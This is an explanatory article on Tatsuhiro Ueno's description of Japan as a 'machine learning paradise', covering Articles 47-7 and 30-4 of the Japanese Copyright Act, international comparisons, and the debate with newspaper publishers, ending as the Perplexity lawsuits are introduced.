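# Tatsuhiro Ueno's description of Japan as a "machine learning paradise"

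## Ueno and the copyright rule that the phrase describes

Tatsuhiro Ueno, a copyright scholar at Waseda University in Tokyo, has called Japan a "machine learning paradise" (機械学習パラダイス). The phrase refers to a rule in the Japanese Copyright Act that lets anyone, including companies, copy protected works for computer analysis, which includes training AI models. Japan's parliament first enacted the rule in 2009 as Article 47-7 and replaced it in 2018 with a broader provision, Article 30-4.

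Ueno has taught at Waseda since 2013 and directs its Research Center for the Legal System of Intellectual Property (RCLIP). He also contributed to the official interpretation of the rule as a member of the Legal Subcommittee, an expert body under the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government agency responsible for copyright. The subcommittee debated AI and copyright in 2023 and 2024 and produced the General Understanding, a non-binding document on how existing copyright law applies to AI.

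### Why training needs an exception

Copyright reserves particular acts to the owner of a work, and reading is not one of them. But a computer cannot process a novel or a photograph without copying it. Ueno (2024), in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, explains that loading a work into a computer is physical replication. It therefore counts as reproduction, which Article 21 of the Act reserves to the owner, even if the copy never leaves the company that made it. The Act's exception for private copying does not apply to a developer, because it covers only personal, family or similarly limited use.

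Taichi Kakinuma, a lawyer who advises AI companies, explained in a 2019 talk on the amended law how copyright applies to each step of the process (*著作権法改正がAI開発に与える「衝撃」*, "The 'impact' of the Copyright Act amendment on AI development", 2019). According to Kakinuma, downloading the data is reproduction, and cleaning and reshaping it is adaptation, both of which are reserved to the copyright owner. Training makes further copies and adaptations, although the learning itself is not legally a use of the work. Without an exception, a developer would need the owner's permission for every step, and would have to license each work or train only on works free of copyright. Ueno (2017) called this a potentially large obstacle to machine learning in *人工知能による“発明”と“創作”* ("'Invention' and 'creation' by artificial intelligence").

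Japanese copyright law has a list of specific exceptions, and a developer has to find one that fits. It has no general fair use defence like that of the United States.

### Article 47-7, the 2009 version

The first exception that fitted machine learning came out of work on other problems. In 2007 the cabinet called for legislation within two years to promote the distribution of digital content. The advisory report behind the resulting amendment, by the Copyright Subdivision of the Cultural Council (文化審議会著作権分科会, 2009), dealt at length with old television programmes, pirated goods and search engines, and also had a section on the use of information in research and development. The Subdivision observed that the existing exceptions no longer matched the line between harmful and harmless uses, and it recommended closing such gaps one by one. The government's one-page outline of the amendment,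 *著作権法の一部を改正する法律の概要*, lists copying for "information analysis research" under "other", next to pictures of artworks in online sales listings.

Publishers offered little resistance on this point. In its 2008 comment on the interim proposals, *法制問題小委員会平成20年度・中間まとめに対する意見*, the Japan Book Publishers Association (日本書籍出版協会) did not oppose an exception for lawfully obtained works that serve only as "material" or "samples" in research, though it firmly objected to one that would let researchers copy books to read them. It wanted developers to obtain permission if they later turned the results into products, but Article 47-7 as enacted contains no such condition.

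The article, in the Ministry of Justice's English text (Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970)), permitted recording a work onto a recording medium or adapting it, but only for information analysis by computer and only as far as necessary. The statute defined information analysis ("data analysis" in the English text) as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works or a large volume of data.

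Shortly before the new rule took effect on 1 January 2010, Akiyama (2009), an official in the agency's copyright division, described it to internet engineers in *著作権法の改正とインターネットについて* ("On the amendment of the Copyright Act and the internet"). His examples were the analysis of web pages, language, music, video and images. The rule did not restrict who could make the copies, but it did not allow the analyst to supply them to outsiders. Under Article 49, a person who used the copies for some other purpose, such as watching or listening, was treated as having made an ordinary reproduction. Akiyama argued that copying for analysis does not aim at enjoying what a work expresses, and so lacks the substance of using a work at all. The 2018 law would rest on the same idea.

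Article 47-7 excluded only database works compiled for people who carry out information analysis. Analysts are the customers for these databases, so a right to copy them freely for analysis would leave their makers with very few sales.

Ueno noted in 2017 that the drafters did not have machine learning in mind, but he argued that the article covered it because machine learning is basically a kind of information analysis by computer.

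### Why the Diet rewrote the rule in 2018

By then a revision was under way. Industry had complained that the Act's exceptions were so specific that a new kind of use could infringe just because the wording didn't cover it, even if it did copyright owners no real harm. According to the Agency for Cultural Affairs (文化庁) in its official guidance on the amendment, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019), the government's advisers surveyed about 3,700 companies and considered adopting American-style fair use.

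The advisers decided against an open-ended defence. Most Japanese companies preferred clear rules to flexible ones and disliked going to court, so the advisers expected such a defence to encourage few additional fair uses. They did expect it to encourage unfair uses, because public understanding of copyright was patchy and owners who sued would often spend more than they recovered (Japan has no statutory damages). They also thought it would leave too much of the legislature's work to judges.

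They proposed sorting uses by how much harm they could do to copyright owners, with more flexible wording where the potential harm was smaller. Uses that normally do no harm would get the most flexible wording, and Article 30-4 belongs to this category. Uses with a minor effect, such as showing a few lines of a book in a search result, would get somewhat tighter wording, which became Article 47-5. Where a use might harm owners more but served some public policy, the legislature would set the limits itself. The Diet passed the amendment on 18 May 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019.

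The case for calling these uses harmless is economic. A work earns money when people pay to read, watch or listen to it. Copyright covers earlier acts, such as copying and distribution, because control over those acts secures the payment. If a copy is not made for anyone to enjoy the work, the owner loses no paying reader, so the agency concludes that such copying does not normally harm the interests that copyright law protects. Only humans can "enjoy" a work in this sense, so a machine that processes novels does not enjoy them.

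This reasoning is partly persuasive, but it assumes that the human audience is the market that matters. An owner who could have sold the same works as training data loses a possible sale when a developer copies them for free. Article 30-4 addresses that loss only in its closing condition.

### Article 30-4, clause by clause

The article consists of a general permission, three examples and the closing condition, known as the proviso. In the English translation by the Copyright Research and Information Center, CRIC (2026), the permission covers any use whose purpose is neither to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" that a work conveys nor to let someone else enjoy them. The examples are information analysis (item ii), tests of recording technology and similar techniques, and processing in which no human perceives what the work expresses. They are only illustrations, so other uses also qualify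 if enjoyment is not one of their purposes.

The Diet slightly changed the 2009 definition of information analysis. It removed the words "by means of a computer", so analysis by hand also qualifies, and it removed "statistical", though English translations, including CRIC's, still print that word. The agency links the second deletion to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which it considers covered as a result. Ueno and Kakinuma had both read the old article as already covering machine learning, so the deletion probably clarified the rule more than it expanded it. Analysis also does not require a large number of works. In the agency's view, a single piece of music can be enough, since it contains a large volume of sounds.

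**No enjoyment purpose.** An act has an enjoyment purpose if it aims to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional wants through watching, reading or otherwise taking in a work. The agency considers the circumstances as well as the user's claims. For example, a company that invites the public to a film screening has an enjoyment purpose even if it calls the screening a test of moving-image technology. Repeatedly copying a painting to check a new printer's colours has no enjoyment purpose.

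Article 30-4 also does not cover uses with a mixed purpose. The agency gives the example of an electronics shop that plays a commercial Blu-ray disc on its televisions so that customers can compare picture quality. The shop mainly aims to sell televisions, but it knows that customers may simply watch the film. The exception likewise does not cover a drawing class that hands out copies of a famous manga as models, even if the main aim is to teach technique. These 2019 examples do not involve AI, but the principle that a second purpose can defeat the exception became central to the 2024 debate over generative models.

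The article allows copying only to the extent necessary, but it sets no cap on the number of works or the share of each work that a person may copy, and the agency says little about what "necessary" means. In the agency's closest example, someone copies artworks to test a new kind of paper. Copying more than the test reasonably requires may suggest that the real purpose is enjoyment.

The 2018 amendment broadened the exception most by permitting use "in any way." Article 47-7 had allowed only recording and adaptation, while Article 30-4 covers every act that copyright controls, including transmission to the public, transfer of copies and translation. It also covers unpublished works, because a developer who gathers material from the web in bulk cannot realistically check whether the owner authorized each item's posting. The agency confirms that commercial uses qualify.

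Kakinuma illustrated the practical difference with an automatic translation system built from text on the web. A company could lawfully collect the text, train the system and sell it both before and after the amendment. The amendment also made it lawful to sell the training dataset, with or without the model, and to share datasets among the members of a developer community. In both cases, the agency requires that recipients use the data only for AI development.

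Under the proviso, the permission does not apply if a use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. According to the agency, the test is whether the use conflicts with the market for the work or obstructs a potential future market, though the courts make the final decision. The agency's standard example carries over the old carve-out. If someone sells a database organised for easy use in information analysis, copying it for analysis cuts into its sales. Kakinuma gave the example of digitising all of Osamu Tezuka's manga and selling the files unchanged as a "dataset for generating Tezuka-style characters".

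Article 47-7 had no such general condition, and the agency had to explain why a law meant to widen the exception seemed to add a restriction. It said the 2009 article covered one narrow situation in which nobody foresaw harm, while Article 30-4 covers uses that nobody can yet imagine. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires that exceptions not unreasonably harm authors, and the proviso keeps the broad new rule within that limit. The agency added that conduct the old article was meant to allow would basically remain lawful.

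Scholars disagree about how much the proviso excludes. Ueno reads it narrowly. He argues that the legislature classed non-enjoyment uses as normally harmless, so unreasonable harm must be the exception, and that a Diet committee resolved in 2018 that uses covered by the old exceptions should remain covered. He concludes that for acts already lawful under Article 47-7, the proviso basically excludes only databases made for analysts. Yasuyuki Echi, another copyright scholar, takes the opposite view. The article's wording does not settle the matter, since it refers to prejudice in general and does not mention databases. Ueno's argument from legislative history is stronger for plain copying, which was lawful before 2018, than for selling datasets, which was not.

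Other limits come from outside Article 30-4. Kakinuma warned that a developer who has validly agreed to licence terms may be in breach of contract even if the copying infringes no copyright. On one approach, which country's law applies depends on where the server is, so a developer in Tokyo who trains on a rented server abroad could not rely on the article.

### Expression and style

Even without Article 30-4, copyright would not protect everything a model learns from a work. The Act, as quoted in CRIC's *Copyright System in Japan*, defines a work as a production "in which thoughts or sentiments are expressed in a creative way". Copyright protects concrete expression, such as the sentences of a novel or the lines of a drawing, but not facts, ideas, or an artist's style. Ueno explains that one work infringes another only if the two share original expression and the later one derives from the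 earlier. A new picture that resembles a painter's work only in style does not infringe, whether a person or a machine made it.

Lawyers therefore assess AI training and output separately. During training, the developer copies whole works, including their protected expression, and needs the exception in Article 30-4 to do so lawfully. At the output stage, lawyers ask whether the generated material contains someone's original expression. If it does, permission to train does not excuse it.

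The two stages can still affect each other, because the purpose of the copying includes what the copier plans to do with the result. In an example from the agency's 2019 guidance, a developer copies photographs of a place to build a 3D computer model of it. If the developer extracts only information about the place, the copying has no enjoyment purpose. But if viewers of the finished model would recognise the essential expressive features of a particular photograph, Article 30-4 does not cover copying that photograph into the model.

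## What Ueno claimed in 2017 and how he defended it

Ueno says he began promoting Japan's exception in 2016, and his list of talks includes one on AI and copyright in Seoul that November. He spoke on the subject again in August 2017, at a workshop in Melbourne held with IJCAI, a major AI research conference. On 9 September 2017 he published a column titled "Machine-Learning Paradise" (機械学習パラダイス) on the website of RCLIP, his research centre at Waseda.

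Ueno kept using the phrase. It appears in the title of his 2018 article for the magazine *Business Hōmu*, in which he credited the amended Copyright Act with opening up the paradise, and in the title of a talk he gave in Jakarta in February 2020. In November 2021 he used it for AI researchers in *情報解析と著作権* (2021) ("Information analysis and copyright"), an article subtitled "Japan as a 'machine learning paradise'" in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

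### The argument of 2017

Ueno set out his reasoning in a 2017 article on AI "invention" and "creation", written for the yearbook of Japio, a Japanese patent information organisation. In a section with the same title as the column, he says that whenever he lectures abroad on AI and copyright, he presents Article 47-7, tells the audience that Japan is a machine learning paradise, and invites them to come and develop AI there. So the phrase was partly advertising, and it described how convenient the rule was for developers, not whether it was fair to authors. In the article, he addresses fairness only by reporting the view of the government's advisers that copying a work for a computer to read does not normally harm the owner.

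Ueno considered it important that Article 47-7 had no non-profit condition, so a company in Japan could run computer analysis for profit. The UK had adopted an exception for computer analysis in 2014, but only for non-commercial research. Researchers there could use their results commercially, but a company could not run the analysis for profit.

Ueno also wrote that the works could come from any country (he mentioned Disney films) and the developer could be a foreign company, as long as the machine learning took place in Japan. The invitation made legal sense because a foreign firm could benefit from the Japanese rule by making its copies in Japan.

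He also predicted that the next amendment would make Japan even more of a paradise. He expected it to let developers release their training data to the public once they had finished with it, and to let companies build datasets purely for others to analyse. This was a fairly safe prediction, since the government's advisers had already backed the change in an April 2017 report. The Diet enacted it in 2018.

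In the article, Ueno asks whether anyone owns the copyright in what an AI system produces, but he does not discuss whether that output might infringe someone else's copyright. A reader could easily conclude that the "paradise" covered the whole process, when Article 47-7 covered only the copying needed for analysis.

He did raise the problem in January 2019, well before the boom in generative AI, during a panel discussion. The transcript appears in 明治大学知的財産法政策研究所's *平成30年著作権法改正の評価と課題* (2019) ("The 2018 Copyright Act amendment: assessment and issues"). Another panellist, the lawyer Kensaku Fukui, had shown a photograph of a hummingbird that software had redrawn to look like fire after learning from a single picture of flames. Ueno thought Article 30-4 could cover the analysis of a single work, but he warned that it would be a problem if original expression from the flame picture remained in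 the result. He recalled Everfilter, an app that turned users' photographs into scenes in the style of the anime director Makoto Shinkai. The app had caused controversy because parts of the skies in Shinkai's own work appeared unchanged in its pictures.

### The Miyazaki example under three laws

In the 2017 article, Ueno illustrates the rule with the example of a developer who copies all the animated films Hayao Miyazaki directed for Studio Ghibli into a computer, analyses their features, and builds a model that generates new films in Miyazaki's style. Ueno says Article 47-7 makes the copying lawful. He says the same of copying all the manga of Akira Toriyama, the creator of *Dragon Ball*, to build a model that draws new manga in Toriyama's style.

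Suppose the developer is a company that intends to sell the model. Article 47-7 permitted "recording", which included loading the films into a computer. The purpose also had to be information analysis. Miyazaki has directed only about a dozen features, which may not be a "large number of works". But the definition also covered a large volume of data, and a two-hour film at 24 frames a second has more than 170,000 frames. Copying had to stay within what the analysis required, and Ueno evidently thought that copying every film met this condition. The exclusion for databases made for analysts did not apply, because Studio Ghibli makes its films for audiences.

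The company therefore needed no permission and owed no payment, as long as it kept its copies to itself and used them only for analysis. A generated film would infringe only if it contained original expression from Miyazaki's films. (Ueno later used Ghibli and Toriyama again as examples of targeted training, which some scholars think the proviso to Article 30-4 may exclude.)

The company would do worse in Europe. Ueno described the British and EU rules in his annex to Xalabarder (2023), *Scoping Study on the Practices and Challenges of Research Institutions*, a report to the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization. Under the British exception, the analysis must be for "the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". A company building a product does not qualify, even if it has bought every film. A university laboratory might qualify and later commercialise its findings,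 but official British guidance warns researchers to be scrupulous about whether the original purpose was non-commercial.

The British government planned to change this. In 2022 it announced an exception for analysis for any purpose, with no right for owners to opt out, and said it wanted to make the UK a global centre for AI innovation. The exception would have let the company copy the films if it had lawful access to them, but the government did not go ahead with the plan.

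The answer is less definite under EU law. In 2017 the EU had only a proposal, with one exception for scientific research. The directive it adopted in 2019 added a second exception, Article 4, which is open to companies. Under Article 4, the company could train its model on copies of Studio Ghibli films to which it had lawful access. It would need a licence if the studio had opted out by expressly reserving the right to such use, for example through a machine-readable notice for works online. The research exception does not allow an opt-out, but only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, can use it.

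The example therefore supports Ueno's claim about commercial developers. It also shows how much the claim depends on the law giving owners no right to refuse. An opt-out right matters most to an owner like Studio Ghibli, whose films are valuable to a developer because they are distinctive and few.

### The comparison with other countries

In 2017, Ueno mainly compared Japan with the UK. He added other places as they passed their own laws. In the slides *生成ＡＩと情報解析規定* ("Generative AI and the information analysis provision"), Ueno (2024) ranked five regimes from the narrowest, the UK's, to the broadest, Japan's. The table combines the slides with his 2023 annex and lists the EU's two exceptions separately.

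| Law | Who may analyse | Purpose | Permitted acts | Lawful access required? | Does the law override contracts that forbid analysis? | Must owners make room for analysis despite technical locks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Anyone | Non-commercial research | Copying | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU, research exception | Research and cultural heritage institutions | Scientific research | Copying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
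| EU, general exception | Anyone | Any, unless the owner opts out | Copying | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | Anyone | Scientific research, probably including commercial research | Copying | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Anyone | Any | Copying; other acts only for verification or joint research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Anyone | Any | Any | No | No | No |

Japan differs most clearly from the others on lawful access. In the other four jurisdictions, a developer must have lawful access to a work to rely on the exception. Japan has no such condition, so a developer doesn't automatically lose the exception because it copied from an unlawful source. Article 30-4 also allows a developer to supply a dataset to other developers, whereas under the British exception, transferring a copy to anyone else is infringement unless the owner has authorised it.

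Japan stands out less on commercial use than it did in 2017. Singapore's 2021 law allows commercial analysis and gives copyright owners no opt-out. According to Ueno's comparison, the Miyazaki company could also train its model in Singapore if it had obtained the films lawfully. Swiss law has no opt-out either. It covers only "scientific research", but commentators whom Ueno cites read that as including applied research by private companies. It is less clear that building a film generator for sale would count as research.

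The last two columns of the table favour Japanese copyright owners, as Ueno points out. A British university doing non-commercial research can ignore a publisher's subscription term that forbids computer analysis, because the law makes the term unenforceable. The Japanese Copyright Act has no equivalent provision, so a Japanese university that ignored such a term might be in breach of contract. Japanese law also has no equivalent of the EU rule that owners who use technical locks must give people entitled to an exception a way to use it. In practice, the Japanese exception is most generous for material that a developer can reach without signing a contract or getting past a technical lock, such as much of the open web.

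The ranking also leaves out the United States, because Ueno compares statutes that specifically address information analysis and American law has none. Developers there rely on fair use, which courts apply case by case. His method is a reasonable way to compare statutes, but a company choosing where to train a model can't use the ranking to judge whether Japan is a better choice than the United States, an obvious alternative. Ueno warns that rigorous international comparisons are not always straightforward.

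Takeshi Maeda, a copyright scholar at Kobe University whom Ueno quotes in the slides, accepts that "paradise" is not an unfair description, because Japan lacks many of the conditions found abroad. But he denies that the exception is too broad or that it takes anything from owners that copyright should protect. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, an industry body, rejected even the description, writing that Japanese law was not that "different" from other countries' law (JIPA 2024).

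### Three justifications

The comparison shows that the exception is broad, but not that it should be. In *AIと著作権* ("AI and Copyright"), a 2024 book he edited with Koji Okumura for the publisher 勁草書房, Ueno distinguishes three ways to justify letting people analyse works without permission.

The public-benefit argument is that the law should allow analysis because it helps research and innovation. Ueno cites the EU directive as an example, since its preamble refers to benefits for researchers and support for innovation.

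Some scholars, including Christophe Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte, argue that research is a fundamental right and that the law must balance it against copyright.

One defense is that the exception reflects an inherent limit of copyright. On this view, copyright was never meant to control analysis, so the exception only marks where the owner's right ends, even though it looks like a restriction on that right.

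The choice between these reasons affects what the law should look like. If the reason is public benefit, a legislature has to compare the benefit with the loss to copyright owners, and it might reasonably require payment or allow an opt-out. A right to research is a strong argument for a university but a weaker one for a company selling Miyazaki-style films. If analysis is outside copyright, it should not matter who does it or whether they profit, and owners have no basis for an opt-out.

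Ueno places Japanese law closest to the inherent-limit view, citing the legislative history of Article 30-4. The government's advisers described uses without an enjoyment purpose as falling outside the "original" exploitation of a work, meaning the kind of use for which copyright exists. They put information analysis in this category because it does not normally deprive the owner of a paying audience. Takuya Akiyama, who had worked on the 2018 amendment, said something similar on the 2019 panel. He understood Article 30-4 as largely confirming the law for uses where most people would think enforcing copyright unnecessary.

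Ueno compares this with trademark law. A business can display a registered mark in a way that formally counts as "use" without using it to tell customers where the goods come from. This is not infringement under Japanese law, because it does not harm what trademark law protects. Similarly, a computer can copy a film without anyone using it as a film.

He presented the argument to an international audience in *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes* (Ueno, 2021), an article in the journal *GRUR International*. In 2017 he had invited foreign developers to use Japanese law, but in talks in Geneva, Cracow and Frankfurt in 2019 and 2020 he asked whether European countries might adopt something like it. In the article, he concedes that the theory "might sound unusual" but points out that some European scholars have proposed similar ones. Alain Strowel, for example, argues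 that copying infringes only if it involves "use as a work". In a 2019 article that Ueno quotes, Rossana Ducato and Strowel say that in text and data mining the work is only a source of information and "there is no public to enjoy the work".

These parallels show that the idea is not unique to Japan, but they are weaker support for the Miyazaki example. Ducato and Strowel were thinking of uses such as searching a collection of books or detecting plagiarism, which give people information about existing works. A film generator makes new works for people to enjoy that may compete with the originals.

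### What the inherent-limit argument has to assume

The argument depends on a view of copyright's purpose. Maeda (2019), in *柔軟な権利制限規定について* ("On the flexible exceptions"), traced the 2018 reform to the idea that copyright protects the payment people make to enjoy a work. In the later article that Ueno quotes, Maeda adds that control over human enjoyment of works gives creators enough incentive to create, so copyright need not extend further.

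That last step is partly an empirical claim, and generative AI could make it false. If audiences watched generated films instead of Miyazaki's, the income from people enjoying his films would fall, even though nobody had watched the copies used for training. A defender of the inherent-limit view can reply that copyright has never protected against competition from works in a similar style. That is a good answer to a claim of infringement, but it does not show that the incentive remains sufficient when a company can produce competing works cheaply and in large numbers.

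The argument also depends on the assumption that the owner has no legitimate claim to income from licensing works as training data. The claim that free copying costs the owner nothing can't establish this, because whether the owner loses a licence fee depends on whether the law requires a licence. In *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* ("AI, machine learning and the rights of individuals"), Masahiro Kurita of Nagoya University writes that having to identify and ask every owner could make AI development prohibitively expensive, but that the power to refuse and to negotiate a price is also an important means of securing creators' economic independence.

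The statute is not fully consistent with the inherent-limit view. Article 47-7 and the proviso to Article 30-4 both protect databases made for analysts, because analysts are their market. If analysis were simply outside copyright, there would be no reason for this protection. It depends on how a work normally earns money, which is not quite the same as whether a human enjoys it. If selling training licences became a normal source of income for film studios or newspapers, the same reasoning might favour them too. Ueno resists this extension by appealing to the history of the 2009 and 2018 laws, and he may well be right about what the legislature intended. But that argument concerns Japanese law and does not establish a limit inherent in copyright everywhere.

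Finally, the argument depends on a workable line between analysing a work and using it for enjoyment. Some lawyers would draw that line strongly in developers' favour. Matsushita (2025), in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について* ("On the application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to machine learning"), argues that no human perceives the works during machine learning, so training cannot have an enjoyment purpose even when the developer wants the model to output expression. On this view, copyright owners would have to rely on their rights against the output. Maeda, by contrast, defends the exception partly because it does not cover training that leads to people enjoying the original works.

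Ueno says at the end of his 2024 slides that it may not be self-evident what counts as non-enjoyment use, or whether such use falls outside the proper scope of copyright. He adds that the answers may change with time and technology.

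## How lawyers, media and policy debates used the phrase

A law firm that advises AI companies used Ueno's phrase in 2018 to praise Japanese law. After generative AI made Article 30-4 controversial, writers began to ask whether Japan was still a paradise, or mentioned the phrase alongside copyright owners' complaints. Several did not credit Ueno, and one article credited someone else.

### Storia's "evolving paradise"

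Taichi Kakinuma wrote Storia Law's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning* shortly before the amended Copyright Act took effect on 1 January 2019. He credited Ueno, linked to the 2017 column and called the phrase "an apt description". He also repeated Ueno's invitation to machine learning developers to come to Japan. He wrote that seminar participants were always greatly surprised when he mentioned Article 47-7, so the rule was probably not well known even among people interested in AI.

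Storia Law called the paradise "evolving" because the amendment would let businesses specialise, with one preparing a dataset and others training on it.

Kakinuma's enthusiasm depended on a narrow reading of the proviso. He accepted that works also have economic value for AI development but argued that copyright does not protect that value, so the proviso should rarely apply.

Storia Law defended this reading in a later article, *Automatic Content Generation AI and Copyright*, which cites Ueno's 2021 "paradise" article. Yasuyuki Echi had argued that the proviso could cover a developer who trains a model on all of Disney's films to make new ones in the same style, because the new films might compete with Disney's. Storia replied that no developer can prove that its model will never generate something similar to an existing work, so if that possibility were enough to trigger the proviso, all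 AI development would infringe. But a court could apply the proviso to Echi's developer, who deliberately copies one studio's films to make rival films, without outlawing models trained on the whole web.

### Why the place of copying matters

A developer can rely on Article 30-4 only if Japanese law governs the copying. Storia Law explained that the law of the place where someone uses a work generally applies, whatever the nationality of the owner or the developer.

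When a developer works over the internet, it is hard to decide where the use takes place. Japanese law applies if the developer and the server are both in Japan. If either is abroad, the answer is unclear, and the developer risks losing the exception. Storia Law therefore advised developers to come to Japan "(physically)".

The firm thought that a company could then run the finished model on a foreign server or license it to a foreign customer. Training usually turns the works into parameters, the numerical settings of the model, rather than keeping them in a recognisable form, so the model is not a derivative work and the company can distribute it without the copyright owners' permission. If this is right, the Japanese rule is worth much more to a developer, who can copy works in Japan and sell the resulting model worldwide. But the argument is weaker for a model that has memorised parts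 of its training data and can reproduce them. It also does not protect the company from foreign law if the model's output infringes copyright abroad.

### New users of the phrase in 2023

By 2023, the spread of image generators had made many more people concerned about AI training. A briefing dated 17 May from the office of the lawmaker Taro Yamada described how Japanese websites had responded. The illustration site pixiv planned to ban users from repeatedly posting imitations of a particular creator's style. Fantia and DLsite, which sell creators' work online, had temporarily stopped handling AI-generated works, although DLsite made an exception for novels and games.

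Two weeks later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Japan a "machine learning paradise" on Twitter. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Japan Sets the Precedent for AI Copyright*, he meant it as praise, arguing that intellectual property law should maximise the public good and not "the power of content owners". The article does not mention Ueno, and it is unclear where LeCun got the phrase. The article also says that copyright in Japan "does not apply to AI training at all", which is wrong because Article 30-4 does not exempt uses with an enjoyment purpose or uses that fall under the proviso.

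Other English-language coverage was more careful. *Training Data Free-For-All*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentioned the exclusion for unreasonable harm and reported that minority-party politicians, visual artists and musicians were pressing for a stricter law.

The Diet and the government discussed the same rule in more formal terms. In a resolution attached to the 2023 Copyright Act amendment and reproduced in Yamada's briefing, an upper house committee noted calls for a clearer interpretation of the proviso and for a way to pay copyright owners, and asked for further discussion of generative AI. In its Intellectual Property Promotion Plan of 9 June, quoted in Ueno's 2024 slides, the government also called for work on concrete examples to clarify when training would unreasonably prejudice owners. Neither the resolution nor the quoted passage uses Ueno's phrase.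 Yamada's briefing doesn't either, even though it compares Japanese law with the law of four other countries.

Yamada's main concern was that the proviso's test was too abstract to guide anyone's conduct. He did not want to leave the problem to the courts, because the Supreme Court would take years to rule. Japanese civil judges also decide on the material the two parties submit, which may not be enough to judge a fast-changing technology.

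### The newspaper publishers' case against the rule

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association presented its objections to the Legal Subcommittee on 16 October 2023. Asia News Network's *Newspaper association urges copyright law revision regarding AI* (2023) reported that the association called for an early revision of the Copyright Act to let owners forbid machine learning on their works, or at least to require developers to ask first. The report does not mention a "paradise", but the association was objecting to the same freedom that Ueno had promoted.

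The association's main example was a search engine that used generative AI to answer questions. It said the answers drew heavily on newspaper articles, including some meant only for subscribers, and contained many expressions that resembled the originals. It also pointed out that newspaper companies sell collections of articles as data for information analysis. It therefore argued that a developer who trains on the articles without permission "unreasonably prejudices" the owners' interests, in the words of the proviso. It repeated its argument on 7 November to a government study group on AI and intellectual property, where, according to the minutes, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary also presented.

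### Maeda's answer

In an article published on 29 January 2024, Takeshi Maeda accepted "machine learning paradise" as a comparison but denied that copyright owners lose anything that copyright should protect. Ueno's slides quote the article at length.

Like Ueno, he thought the legislature had only spelled out a limit that was always inherent in copyright. He argued that it had not sacrificed copyright owners' interests to help generative AI businesses. He also thought that the rule was sound policy and that the thinking behind it was not unique to Japan.

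Maeda accepted that owners are harmed if people enjoy works a developer used as training data, but Article 30-4 does not permit that use. He suggested that the Japanese test protects owners as much as necessary, and better than foreign tests based on whether the purpose is commercial or scientific. For example, a non-profit project that copied novels for people to read would fail the Japanese test.

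Maeda and the publishers agree more than their conclusions suggest. A search engine that gives users passages from subscriber-only articles is letting them read those articles, which is the kind of use Maeda says the law already forbids. The publishers may still have trouble enforcing the law, because such use may be hard to prove or expensive to litigate.

The main disagreement is over the market for training data. A developer who can copy articles from the web for free has less reason to buy them from the newspaper. Under Maeda's reasoning, the newspaper has no claim to that lost sale, because nobody reads the articles when a computer analyses them. But the proviso protects databases sold for analysis, and lawyers disagree about what that implies.

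Storia Law took the "interests" in the proviso to mean income from people who enjoy the work. Matsushita also favours a broad exception but reads the proviso in almost the opposite way, arguing that it should apply only when a use harms the owner's income from the market for non-enjoyment purposes. On his reading, the publishers could allege lost data sales as the relevant harm, but they would still have to show that copying articles from the web interferes with that market.

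The publishers also lose readers who get what they need from an AI answer without visiting the newspaper's website. The association raised this problem, known as "zero-click search", in a June 2025 statement. Copyright law may offer little help, because an answer that reports the same news in new words can draw readers away from a newspaper's website without infringing copyright. This economic loss is real, but it differs from the kind Maeda denied.

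The publishers' proposed amendment would also have limited reach. If a developer abroad copied Japanese articles to a server in another country, that country's law would probably govern the copying, and a Japanese right to refuse might not apply.

### "Still a paradise?"

By April 2024, lawyers writing in English were asking whether the phrase still applied. Okamoto and Yoshikawa (2024) took up the question in *Is Japan still a machine learning paradise?*, which the trade publication World IP Review published on 18 April, a month after the General Understanding came out. They wrote that LeCun had "originally declared" Japan a machine learning paradise, but Ueno had published his column more than five years before LeCun's post.

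They concluded that Japan is "probably not" a paradise, mainly because the law is uncertain. They thought the General Understanding left enough questions open to dampen developers' optimism and did little to reassure creators. They also worried that a developer could lose the exception because of even a minor enjoyment purpose, but noted that developers rarely train a model so that people can enjoy the training works themselves.

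This does not contradict Ueno's comparison, because a rule can be broader than its foreign counterparts and still leave a developer unsure whether a particular project is legal. Okamoto and Yoshikawa also did not compare Article 30-4 with other countries' exceptions. They favoured a different system, called Data Income, which would pay creators for contributing training data. Okamoto had discussed that idea in an article published in 2017, the same year as Ueno's column.

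Eight days later, the lawyer Kozo Yabe published *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* in a newsletter of AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property. Yabe (2024) asked in a heading whether Japan was "still considered a paradise for Generative AI development", without crediting anyone for the phrase. He did not answer directly, but noted that a minority of commentators would apply the exception whenever enjoyment is not the main purpose, a view that would make Japan considerably more attractive to developers. He also noted that Japanese news organisations, despite their persistent criticism, had not yet sued over Article 30-4.

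The patent attorney Seiichi Ueda used the phrase neutrally in February 2025. He wrote in the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *Topics on AI Products* that Japan "is sometimes described as" a paradise for machine learning because it allows such wide use of works. He did not say who had described it that way. He next described the fears of the newspaper association and other groups that creators would receive no share of the value of AI training and could no longer afford to create. He added that some people thought the provision needed revision because its drafters had not anticipated generative AI.

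### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

Yabe had noted the absence of lawsuits, but in August 2025 three Japanese newspaper companies sued Perplexity, an American startup whose service answers questions by collecting and summarising material from the web. Ota and Sasaki (2025), lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, described the suits in a newsletter of 11 December 2025, *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* ("The Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi suits against Perplexity").

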